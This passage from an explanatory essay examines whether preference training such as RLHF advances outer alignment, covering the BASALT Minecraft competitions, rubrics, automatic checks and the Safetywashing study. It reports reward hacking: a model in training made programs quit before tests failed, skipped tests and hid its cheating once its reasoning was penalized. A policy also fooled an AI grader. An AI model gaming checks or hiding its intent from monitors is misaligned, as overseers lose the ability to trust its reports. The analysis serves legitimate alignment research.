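Leike warns that realistic flaws are hard to produce. Evaluators who catch nine out of ten inserted errors may still miss most of the errors a policy makes after long training on their judgements, because that training rewards the errors they fail to notice.

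## How preference training compares with other ways to specify behaviour

If preference-based training solves the specification problem, it should do well on tasks that people can judge but can't easily score. Researchers built the MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 around four such tasks in Minecraft, a video game about exploring and building in a world made of blocks.

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) explain in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* why they wanted a new test. In many Atari games, a player who makes the wrong moves dies or gets stuck, so a system can learn much of the goal from the game itself, and systems driven only by curiosity tend to score well. Simulated robotics tasks can have the same problem. In one experiment, a system that received a constant reward reached about a third of an expert's score on Hopper, because staying upright for longer earns more. Christiano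 and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2017 robotics tasks, but in other tests it can make a method for learning from people look better than it is.

### Four tasks without a score

Minecraft doesn't push players towards any one goal. The organisers described each task in a paragraph of English and gave the teams no reward function:

- **Cave.** Find a natural cave within three minutes, without digging down to one.
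- **Waterfall.** Build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then take a scenic picture of it.
- **Animal pen.** Build a pen next to a village house and get at least two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village.
- **House.** Build a house in the style of the village, again without harming it, and then give a short tour.

A programmer can count some actions that correlate with success. People building the house right-clicked about 180 times on average, mostly to place blocks. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, who published the competition's data in *BEDD* (2023), suggest tracking such counts during training but warn against optimizing them, since a policy rewarded for clicks could place blocks anywhere.

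Teams could use any method, as long as the trained system saw only what the organisers allowed it to see. Human judges then watched pairs of videos and said which system had done the task better. The organisers turned these judgements into ratings with TrueSkill, which ranks players from their match results. For each task, they subtracted the average rating from each system's rating and divided by the standard deviation, or by 1 if the standard deviation was below 1. The final score is the average over the four tasks, so a score near zero is about average for the group.

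### The 2022 results

In 2022 every team could start from VPT, an OpenAI model that had learned to play Minecraft from videos and could already move around the world. The organisers also supplied more than 600 hours of recorded human play. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these scores:

| Entry | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
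| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Expert human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Plain imitation | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS (preferences) | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
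| KABasalt (preferences) | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp won by splitting each task into parts. A version of VPT, trained further on the cave recordings, moved the agent around. Detectors trained on thousands of hand-labelled images identified caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. When a detector found the right place, a script took over. For the house, the script ran fixed sequences of actions to build pillars, walls and doors. The programmers therefore specified much of the behaviour directly and used machine learning mainly for recognition and movement.

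None of the top three teams trained on preferences. UniTeam searched the human recordings for the moment most like the current one and copied the player's next actions. It searched again after 128 steps, or sooner if the two situations had become too different. The third team, voggite, improved plain imitation by giving more weight to rare but important actions, such as pouring out the water.

KAIROS and KABasalt both won research prizes, which the competition's advisers awarded for interesting ideas even when the scores were low. KAIROS had people compare videos of its policy during training and fitted a reward model to their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. It then trained the policy to get high reward and to imitate the recordings. KABasalt also started with imitation and planned to continue with a reward model. The team spent much of its effort making VPT compatible with existing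 reinforcement learning software.

Neither KAIROS nor KABasalt was clearly worse than plain imitation. KAIROS scored slightly higher on the cave and the house and slightly lower on the pen and the waterfall. KABasalt scored higher on the house, lower on the cave and the pen, and the same on the waterfall. Preference training produced no visible gain on tasks chosen to suit it, while detectors and scripts raised the average by about one point over plain imitation. The winner still scored 1.44 points below the weaker human.

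### How much the competition tested

These results are poor evidence about what preference training could do with more resources. To verify the leading entries, the organisers retrained them with at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of computing for all four tasks, on a single graphics card released in 2014.

The limit on computing was probably the more serious one. In 2017, evaluators made about 5,500 comparisons in five hours. At that pace, ten hours would give about 11,000 comparisons, or 2,750 for each of four tasks. Minecraft videos can take much longer to judge, but a team could have shown short clips. Learning from a reward, however, requires a lot of trial and error. The house task allows 14,400 steps, and at each step a policy chooses one of 8,641 button combinations and one of 121 camera movements, which makes about a million possible actions.

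Imitation also had far more human data. People had spent over 600 hours demonstrating the tasks, but could spend at most ten hours judging attempts. The preference entries used the demonstrations too, so the competition compared imitation alone with imitation plus a little feedback. Only two of the entries the organisers describe added feedback, and both teams were still developing their methods.

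Human comparisons were useful for ranking the entries even though the best ones weren't trained on them. The 2022 ranking uses 3,049 comparisons by 65 people, after the organisers threw out 417 poor answers. On every task, the judges put both human experts above every AI system. This supports half of the case for preference training, because people could recognise good behaviour that nobody had defined in code.

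The judges found it harder to choose between systems that were all fairly bad. They called 28% of the cave comparisons and 44% of the animal pen comparisons draws. A team that trains on comparisons faces the same difficulty early on, when every clip shows a failure.

### The 2021 results and later work

The first competition didn't test training on human comparisons. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that none of the top teams collected human feedback during training. KAIROS, which had some of the same members as in 2022, won with a score of 0.67, followed by obsidian with 0.61 and NotYourRL with 0.55. Plain imitation scored −0.21. The organisers say that judging the videos again might well have changed the order of the top three. Scores are relative to each year's entrants, so the 2021 and 2022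 scores can't be compared.

KAIROS won in 2021 with much the same method that GoUp used a year later. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team labelled 81,888 images to train a classifier for scenes such as a cave or an open space. A program used the classifier's output to choose the next subtask. The system learned to navigate by imitation, but the team scripted most of the other subtasks.

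The team then had seven people make 268 comparisons between this system and three alternatives. The average TrueSkill ratings were 32.6 for human players, 25.5 for the full system, 24.2 for a version with scripted navigation, and 20.3 for imitation alone. Each rating was uncertain by about 1.4 to 1.9 points, so learned navigation may not have helped, but adding scripts to imitation clearly did. On the waterfall task, the full system rated slightly above the human players, but the team had picked the human recordings at random, and the players didn't always complete the task.

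The NotYourRL team trained a reward model on comparisons but ran out of time to collect human judgements. It labelled pairs of clips automatically, always ranking human play above the policy's play, the policy's play above random actions, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels correctly more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training the policy with it didn't visibly improve the policy. The team submitted a version trained only by imitation.

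The team suspected that the labels carried too little information about the task. For example, a reward model could learn to recognise a human player's smooth camera movements without learning anything about waterfalls. Real judgements might have worked better, though the 2022 entries that used them offer little support for this.

Members of KAIROS continued this work in *DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023) on a simpler task, collecting up to four logs by chopping trees. They again replaced human judgements with the rule that human play always beats the policy's play. The DIP-RL policy sometimes collected all four logs, but a simpler imitation method, which gives each recorded human step a reward of 1 and each of the policy's steps a reward of 0, collected 13.8% more logs on average. Each method had only one training run. Novoseller and colleagues suggest that their reward model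 made learning unstable because it kept changing.

The most favourable later result comes from *Preference Goal Tuning* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024). They left the networks of two pretrained Minecraft models unchanged and adjusted only the goal, a list of 512 numbers that specifies the model's task. To do this, they used a version of DPO that compares whole attempts. Across 17 tasks, the two models' results improved by 72% and 82% on average.

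These percentages overstate the typical gain because some starting rates were tiny. On one task, success rose from 1.2% to 7.4%, a 517% improvement. More importantly, Zhao and colleagues took nearly all their preferences from rewards that the game already provides, and excluded building tasks because the game has no rewards for them. The experiment is good evidence that comparisons can train a capable starting model efficiently, but it offers little evidence about behaviour that has no reward function.

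One small test used human rankings on the task of climbing a hill. With 40 good and 40 bad attempts, the rating rose from 24.8 to 26.0, each with an uncertainty of about 0.9. The gain is encouraging but too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. Milani and colleagues reported that, by 2023, no system had matched human players on the BASALT tasks.

### Demonstrations

Demonstrations require somebody who can do the task and a record of their actions. The simplest way to learn from them is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict what the person did next. As *Optimus-2* (2025) writes it, training minimizes

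$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln p(a_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, g),$$

where $o_{1:t}$ is everything the policy has seen so far, $a_{t+1}$ is the person's next action and $g$ is the goal. If the policy gave the person's action a probability of 0.5, the loss for that step is 0.69. At 0.9 it is 0.11. Nobody has to say what the task is for, and the policy gets useful information from every step, where a comparison gives at most one bit about a whole clip.

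The usual failure is drift away from the situations in the recordings. A policy that makes a serious mistake once in a thousand steps has a 97% chance of making at least one over the 3,600 steps of the cave task. It may then be somewhere no human player went, such as the bottom of a lake, and the recordings contain no example of how to get out. The winning team of 2021 had to script an escape from water.

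Long tasks are also hard for a policy with a short memory. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) notes that the 2022 imitation baseline could remember only a short stretch of what it had seen, which made it hard to carry out a plan for the waterfall, the pen or the house. A policy that no longer has the water's location in memory has no cue for when to turn round and take the picture. The obsidian team's 2021 policy had a longer memory, and it learned to stay near the waterfall.

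Copying also doesn't tell a policy which of its habits to drop. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training on only the best of a model's own attempts, without the bad ones. On one task, this cut the success rate from 42% to 18%, while training on good and bad attempts together raised it to 57%. On three other tasks, copying good attempts changed little and comparisons gave clear gains. (The attempts came from the model, so this isn't a test of human demonstrations.)

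Demonstrations and comparisons therefore work best together. Training on demonstrations gets a policy to the point where some of its attempts are good, and comparisons can then separate those from the rest. Ouyang and colleagues trained their language model in this order. Comparisons can in principle make a policy better than the people who demonstrated the task, since people can often recognise better work than they can produce.

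### Reward code written by language models

OpenAI's hand-written reward for a backflip had already shown that a reward can be easier to write than people assume. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write reward functions. GPT-4 takes the simulator's code and a task description and writes several candidates. The software trains a policy on each, measures their performance, and returns the results to GPT-4, which writes improved versions. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. One of them helped a simulated hand learn to spin a pen.

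This weakens the claim that nobody can write rewards for complicated physical skills. But the specification problem remains, because Eureka still needs a score to tell which candidate worked. Such a score is often easy to write but hard to learn from. A programmer can easily check whether a door is open, for example, but a robot rewarded only for opening it may never discover the handle. Eureka finds intermediate rewards that lead the policy to open the door. When the goal is a beautiful waterfall, Eureka has no score for judging the candidates.

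People can help choose a reward function by comparing videos of policies trained on different candidates. In *REvolve* (2025), Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues had people compare pairs of policies in tasks such as simulated driving, and kept the reward functions whose policies people preferred. A language model then combined and altered those functions. The resulting rewards produced better driving than rewards designed by experts. The final reward is ordinary code that a programmer can read and correct, and people only choose between versions of it.

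A policy can exploit this code just as it can exploit a hand-written reward, and the search makes that more likely if it selects candidates by a faulty score. The code is also limited to quantities that the simulator provides. A simulator usually provides the angle of a door, but the BASALT systems received little more than an image of the game, and no variable in it records whether a house fits the style of the village.

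### Written principles and rubrics

For language models, developers can write the specification in plain English and have another model apply it. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles about harmful answers. One model criticised and revised its own answers according to the principles, and learned from the revisions. An AI system then chose the less harmful of two answers, and these choices trained a reward model. People still compared answers for helpfulness. The method is still preference-based training, but an AI judges harmfulness using written instructions that anyone can read.

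Rubrics make the instructions more specific. A rubric lists what a good answer to one particular question should contain, and an AI grader checks each item. If $w_i$ is the weight of an item and $c_i$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward can be

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose somebody asks about sudden chest pain. Telling them to call an ambulance might have a weight of 5, asking about other symptoms 2, and plain language 1. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance gets $3/8$. An evaluator who compares two answers for general quality might well prefer this one if it reads better.

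Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of training in *Rubrics as Rewards*. On a set of medical conversations, it gave results up to roughly 30% better than training on a single overall score from an AI grader. The test also used rubrics, so part of the gain may come from training on criteria similar to those in the test.

The author of a rubric has to list what matters, which is part of what makes a reward function hard to specify. Anything missing from the list earns no credit, and an answer can mention every item and still be bad. A rubric for the waterfall task could list flowing water, a mountain and a clear view, but the grader would still have to judge whether the result was beautiful.

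The grader can also be wrong in ways that a policy learns to exploit. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only a short opening phrase, because the AI grader marked such replies as correct. In further tests, several widely used models sometimes accepted a single punctuation mark as a correct answer. Replacing people with AI graders therefore removes some errors of attention but introduces others that a human evaluator would be unlikely to make.

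### Automatic checks and their exploitation

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often train a model without an evaluator. A program can compare the model's answer with a known answer, or run tests on the code the model writes. Each check takes very little compute, so the model can attempt each problem many times.

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that it had trained one model by reinforcement learning using only automatic rewards for correct answers and the required format. According to its paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's accuracy on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The company chose not to use a learned reward model for this stage, partly because a policy might exploit one during such long training.

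That choice is a practical argument against learned rewards wherever a reliable check exists. A learned reward model can mispredict on outputs unlike its training data, but comparing an answer with a known one requires no prediction. The comparison covers only the final answer, however, so a policy that reaches it by bad reasoning or a lucky guess gets the same reward as one that reasons correctly.

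Tests for code are less reliable, because they check only some of what a program should do. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI report that a model in training learned to make programs quit before the tests could fail, which the checking software counted as a pass. It also learned to skip the tests altogether. The model often stated in its reasoning that it planned to cheat, so a second model that read the reasoning could catch it. When the researchers penalized such statements, the model learned to leave them out but kept cheating.

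The automatic check here was a hand-written reward function with a loophole, like the table robot's. Developers can close each loophole once they find it. A person who could read code would probably have preferred an honest program to the cheating one, but Wen and colleagues' results suggest that a hurried evaluator might not have noticed the difference.

### How much training still uses human comparisons

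Leading developers generally don't disclose what share of their training depends on human comparisons, so outsiders can't tell how much of a current model's behaviour comes from those comparisons. The answer would also depend on the measure, since a few thousand comparisons might determine a chatbot's manner while using a tiny share of the training compute.

DeepSeek's published account gives a partial example. The company used automatic checks for mathematics, code and logic, and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, where it had no such checks. But another DeepSeek model, rather than people, judged the roughly 66,000 pairs of answers used to train the helpfulness reward model. The training still used preferences, but human judgement entered only indirectly, through whatever had shaped the judging model.

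## When a capability gain counts as progress on outer alignment

In *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment*, a 2022 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant wrote that RLHF had solved the alignment problem of getting a robot to do a backflip. The participant said the robot would crash with a hand-written reward but did a nice backflip with RLHF. A critic replied that by this definition every advance in capability solves an alignment problem. A bigger language model would solve the problem of pretending to be Barack Obama, connecting a model to a robot would solve the problem of folding towels, and a model that ran on less electricity would solve the problem of not causing climate change. The critic granted that one could call all of these alignment problems, but thought the term would become much less useful.

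The reply refutes the claim as the participant stated it, since a capability can be new and welcome without being progress on outer alignment. But the critic's examples differ from the backflip in what changed. The bigger language model is still trained to predict the next word and is just better at it. The robot arm gives an existing model a new way to act. In the backflip experiment, Christiano and colleagues kept the same robot and training settings and changed only the reward.

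A better rule has to separate these cases. At least four tests seem plausible:

1. **New behaviour.** The system does something people want that it didn't do before.
2. **Robustness.** The system's objective withstands more optimization before the results get worse.
3. **Elicitation.** The system now uses an ability it already had in the way people intended.
4. **Safety beyond capability.** The system does better on a safety measure than its general capability would predict.

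InstructGPT, the name that Ouyang and colleagues gave to their models trained with human feedback, is a useful case to set beside the backflip. So are a larger language model and longer training on tasks that a program can check:

| Change | New behaviour | Robustness | Elicitation | Safety beyond capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backflip from comparisons | Passes | Not measured | Fails, on a strict reading | No measure to apply |
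| InstructGPT | Passes | Not measured | Mostly passes | Mixed |
| Larger language model | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Longer training on checkable tasks | Passes | Fails | Partly passes | Unclear |

### New behaviour and robustness

Everything in the table passes the new-behaviour test, as does the towel-folding robot. The test excludes only changes that nobody finds useful. A striking demonstration can also make a method look more complete than it is. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, which introduces the method with the backflip, acknowledges that its writer once considered RLHF a "not-too-bad-solution" to outer alignment.

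Robustness is much closer to outer alignment in the bounded sense. A larger reward model can count as progress by this test, because larger reward models withstood more optimization in the experiments with gold rewards. The same increase in the size of the policy does not count, because it leaves the objective unchanged. This answers the critic's reductio without denying that capability and alignment are connected.

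Longer training on checkable tasks doesn't count as progress on outer alignment for a different reason. It applies more optimization to an objective without increasing how much optimization the objective can withstand before it stops matching what the designers want. If a model learns to skip the tests for its code, another month of training on the same tests will make it skip them more reliably. A team that fixed the tests would have made progress on outer alignment, even if the model then passed fewer of them.

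Researchers rarely have the evidence to apply the robustness test. Even for the backflip, nobody has measured whether the learned reward was more robust than the hand-written one. Most experiments report only how well a system does when training stops. A strict version of the test would also exclude every partial improvement developers have made so far.

### InstructGPT

The InstructGPT experiments from 2022 separate capability from the training objective better than most experiments do. Ouyang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with GPT-3's architecture and asked people to compare their answers with those of the original GPT-3 models. People preferred the answers of the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

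The test prompts came from people using early versions of InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, and the contractors who judged the outputs had also supplied the training data. Either could have biased the comparison, so the team repeated it with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and with contractors who had contributed nothing to training. The results hardly changed.

A gain in general capability wouldn't explain why people preferred the smaller model, or why InstructGPT got worse at some things. After ordinary RLHF, scores fell on two tests of reading comprehension, a test of common sense, and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax, and worry that developers will avoid aligned models if the loss is large.

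Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning reduced the performance losses. The model then did better than GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still did worse at reading comprehension and translation. Using a stronger KL penalty instead greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

An example from Ouyang and colleagues shows why the objective mattered. They asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story requests, and InstructGPT wrote a story. GPT-3's reply was reasonable for a system that predicts text, since a story request on a web page may well come from a list of them. A better predictor might produce the same reply, which is why Ouyang and colleagues call next-word prediction misaligned. Training on human judgements replaced it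 with an objective closer to what users want. This is progress in the bounded sense, even though the team didn't measure how much optimization the new objective could withstand.

The new objective also had faults. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors it might depend on. The researchers suspect that this came partly from their instructions, which told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. The reward model then learned to favour hedging in general. InstructGPT could have given the obvious answer, and did mention that the pumpkin might be obliterated, but the reward encouraged vagueness.

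The team's training priorities also differed from what it cared about most. It told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because, the researchers write, "this is what we really care about". They left the conflict between these aims to later work, and the model usually followed harmful instructions. When the researchers told it to be toxic, it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

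This case is a problem for the elicitation test because the test doesn't specify whose intention counts. InstructGPT was using an ability it already had as the user intended, but the developers' intention was different. Producing more toxic text on request counts as progress on outer alignment only if the developers wanted the model to obey every request.

The results on safety measures were mixed. In tasks where the answer should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, even though people preferred its answers to those of a model a hundred times larger.

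InstructGPT wrote about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, and about the same amount without that instruction. It was no less biased on two standard tests. Human approval, truthfulness and bias therefore did not change together in this training run, and a single alignment score would have hidden most of the differences.

### Whether training adds abilities or brings them out

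If preference training mostly directs abilities that a model already has, its successes are easier to count as alignment. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, says that this training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting. OpenAI argues that the training could teach the model little that was new, because it used less than 2% as much computing and data as GPT-3's original training.

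The paper's compute figures support this. The original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ calculations a second for a day. Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6% as much, and the earlier stage of imitating written answers took 4.9. This makes extensive new abilities unlikely, but a model might still learn a narrow skill with very little compute if it already has most of what the skill requires.

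Prompting gives more direct evidence. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to place before requests so that GPT-3 would follow instructions. They used the version that scored best on the reward model. With it, GPT-3's answers lost to InstructGPT's 71% of the time instead of 85%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 85% corresponds to a difference in reward of $\ln(0.85/0.15)$, or 1.73, and 71% to 0.90. So the added text closed about half the gap without training the model. The calculation assumes that a single scale describes people's preferences, which is only roughly true.

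InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code. The contractors can't have taught it French or Python, because more than 96% of the training data was in English and very little concerned programming. GPT-3 could do some of these tasks too, with more careful prompting. In one example, GPT-3 answered a question about a program correctly about half the time. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the point and didn't measure how often InstructGPT succeeded. It sometimes replied to French instructions in English.

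Some of the improvement came from the contractors' roughly 13,000 demonstrations rather than from comparisons. People liked GPT-3's answers least. They preferred its answers when it was given a prompt, then those of a model trained only to imitate written answers, and most of all those of a model also trained on comparisons. The team also trained two other versions of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a different public collection of language tasks. InstructGPT beat each of them in nearly four comparisons out of five. The kind of data evidently mattered more than the amount, which again suggests that training taught the model how to use abilities it already had.

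Best-of-n sampling is a cleaner test for language models in general, because any improvement must come from answers the model could already write. In the experiments with gold rewards, it raised the gold reward at first, so at least that part of the gain was elicitation.

The same idea could help with longer training on checkable tasks. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, which gives it an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If training raises its success rate to 70%, training has mostly made an existing ability reliable. If the model failed in 10,000 attempts before training and succeeds regularly afterwards, it is fairer to say training added the ability. No sharp line separates these cases, and a person who could solve a problem once in 10,000 attempts wouldn't normally claim to know how to solve it.

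DeepSeek's model could already solve some competition problems before its training on automatic checks. We can't tell from its average score at that point whether it solved every problem occasionally or a few problems always, so we don't know how much of its later ability was new. OpenAI's argument about resources applies to a model from 2022 and shouldn't be extended to much longer training. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that even the demonstration stage now often uses millions of examples, some written by AI systems.

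Even with a clear answer, defining progress as elicitation would be too narrow. The simulated robot had never done a backflip, so comparisons gave it both the ability and the goal. If we said it already had the ability because its body and learning algorithm also produced a backflip with the hand-written reward, then almost anything a system can learn would count as an ability it already has, and the test would exclude very little.

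### Safety measures that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether common safety tests measure anything apart from general capability. They define safetywashing as presenting capability improvements as advances in safety. Like the critic in the LessWrong discussion, they object to a definition under which every more capable model counts as safer, but they tried to settle the question with data.

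They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They then calculated one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores along which the models differ most. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the test scores. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

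| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, judged by AI | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | People's preferences between answers | 62.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
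| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. About half of the safety tests correlated with capability at around that level or higher, which made them hard to distinguish from further capability tests. The amount of computing used to train a model predicted many of the safety scores about as well as its capability did. Ren and colleagues conclude that a developer can improve its results on human preferences simply by training a bigger model.

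This supports the critics of preference training on one important point. People's preference for a new chatbot over an old one is, by itself, poor evidence that its developer has got better at specifying behaviour, because people like correct, well-written answers and a more capable model produces more of them. Defenders who cite polite chatbots as evidence need to compare them with equally capable models first.

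More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations, but they behaved no better in the text adventures and were more inclined to repeat a user's opinion. These results suggest that a capability gain may help a reward model recognise a bad action without ensuring that a policy will avoid it. Ren and colleagues offer this only as a possible pattern, and insist that researchers measure the correlation for each new test instead of inferring it from an argument.

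How a researcher calculates a score can also decide the result. Calibration means that a model is as confident as it should be. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the model's stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. It can be split into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{(a-c)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{refinement}},$$

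where, for answers given with the same confidence $c$, $a$ is the share that are right. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and says 80%. Its score is $0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10$. Another is right 60% of the time and says 60%, which is perfectly calibrated, and its score is $0 + 0.24 = 0.24$. The badly calibrated model wins because it knows more. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had one of 20.1%.

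Human preferences may reflect both a model's competence and its good intentions in much the same way, but no formula separates the two. InstructGPT's comparison of model sizes partly makes up for this by showing how preferences changed when capability fell and the training objective changed.

A high correlation doesn't prove that training objectives contribute nothing. The companies that spend the most on computing probably also spend the most on human feedback, and both could raise a model's rank. Ren and colleagues' results for base models, which haven't been tuned on human feedback, partly address this concern. The correlation between capability and MT-Bench was still 64.2%, and some of the best base models beat many chat models. Capability clearly matters on its own, but feedback could matter too.

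A correlation of 62.1% between two rankings means that capability accounts for about 39% (the square of the correlation) of the variation in people's preferences, so a particular model could be far better liked than its capability predicts. Ren and colleagues' calculation is about whole tests, and it can't show whether any one model's improvement came from a better reward.

A training method's success can also be hard to detect once every company uses it. Suppose a new method makes models follow instructions in proportion to how well they understand them. If every model on sale was trained with it, instruction-following will correlate almost perfectly with capability among those models. Someone who looks only at them would conclude that the method makes no difference.

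Ren and colleagues partly accept this. They say that researchers should judge a safety method by whether it makes safety improve as models grow, as well as by the scores it produces. Their figures are consistent with chat tuning having had something like this effect. Scores correlated more strongly with capability among chat models than among base models, on both MT-Bench (78.7% against 64.2%) and TruthfulQA (81.2% against 69.7%), and truthfulness also rose more steeply with capability in the chat models. The two groups differ in other ways, so tuning may not be the reason. Tuning made calibration worse, with an average error 11.5% higher in chat models.

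Ren and colleagues are least convincing on scalable oversight. They found correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% for two sets of difficult questions used in oversight experiments, and concluded that this research is highly liable to safetywashing. But a debate experiment uses such questions to measure whether the same judge makes better decisions with a critic than without one, not how many questions a model can answer. Ren and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that rules about keeping the model the same have been weak in the past, and that later researchers tend to ignore them once a test becomes popular. That is a reason to check how people use a test, but it doesn't count against an experiment that followed the rule.

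The sample consists of models from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but the approach can still help assess newer claims. For example, Anthropic's models became more capable during the same months in which their results in Leike's automated audits improved, so the trend alone doesn't show that safety improved beyond what capability would explain. Comparing two versions of one model, trained with and without the added safety data, would provide much better evidence. If capability tends to worsen a fault such as sycophancy, even an unchanged score in a more capable model could be an achievement.

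Measuring safety gains beyond those explained by capability works best as a check on claims of progress. It shouldn't define progress, because a larger model would then get no credit for fixing a real fault. If a model misreads a request because it doesn't understand the words, and a larger one understands them, the user's problem is gone. Ren and colleagues' advice fits this case well. Researchers who want to reduce risk should leave such faults to the companies already building larger models, and work on those that will remain or get worse. They also warn that the larger model isn't necessarily safer overall. In their data, more capable models knew considerably more about biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

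A controlled comparison seems more informative than any of these tests alone for deciding whether a gain is progress on outer alignment. Researchers would train the same starting model on two different objectives, using the same amount of computing for each, and measure the results by a standard that neither objective used. The backflip and InstructGPT comparisons come fairly close to this, which is why they are better evidence than a list of what newer models can do. Both lack an independent standard for the behaviour people wanted, because human judges supplied the training signal and also decided whether it had worked.

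### Whether the gain was worth its cost

A method can make progress on outer alignment and still do more harm than good. If it makes AI systems more profitable, companies may invest more and reach dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Critics made this argument against RLHF after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano replied that RLHF didn't matter much to the AI business at the time, because imitation worked nearly as well and developers could fix many obvious problems in cruder ways. He also thought RLHF didn't add the kinds of capability most relevant to risk, and affected risk only indirectly by making systems more useful. He compared holding it back on those grounds to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

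A critic in the comments found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. The critic thought that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an investment of about $10 billion would have, and that at least half of this effect was due to RLHF.

Christiano gave other reasons for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users, put it where anyone could try it, and released it when most people hadn't noticed how capable language models had become. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have noticed how capable the models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

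Two earlier models offered some evidence. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano considered the difference between them modest. One commenter who used the models most days found the step from the untuned model to text-davinci-002 much larger than the step from there to text-davinci-003, and another found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation than text-davinci-002. The models may also have differed in other ways, such as their training data. Because text-davinci-002 already relied on human ratings, a small difference between it and text-davinci-003 is better evidence about the value of reinforcement learning than about the value of human judgement.

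The critic later pointed to Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which became known for hostile replies. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as one commenter guessed, imitation alone had produced something the critic called "economically unviable". Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Another commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, which matters to a company worried about its reputation. That would explain both observations, but nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

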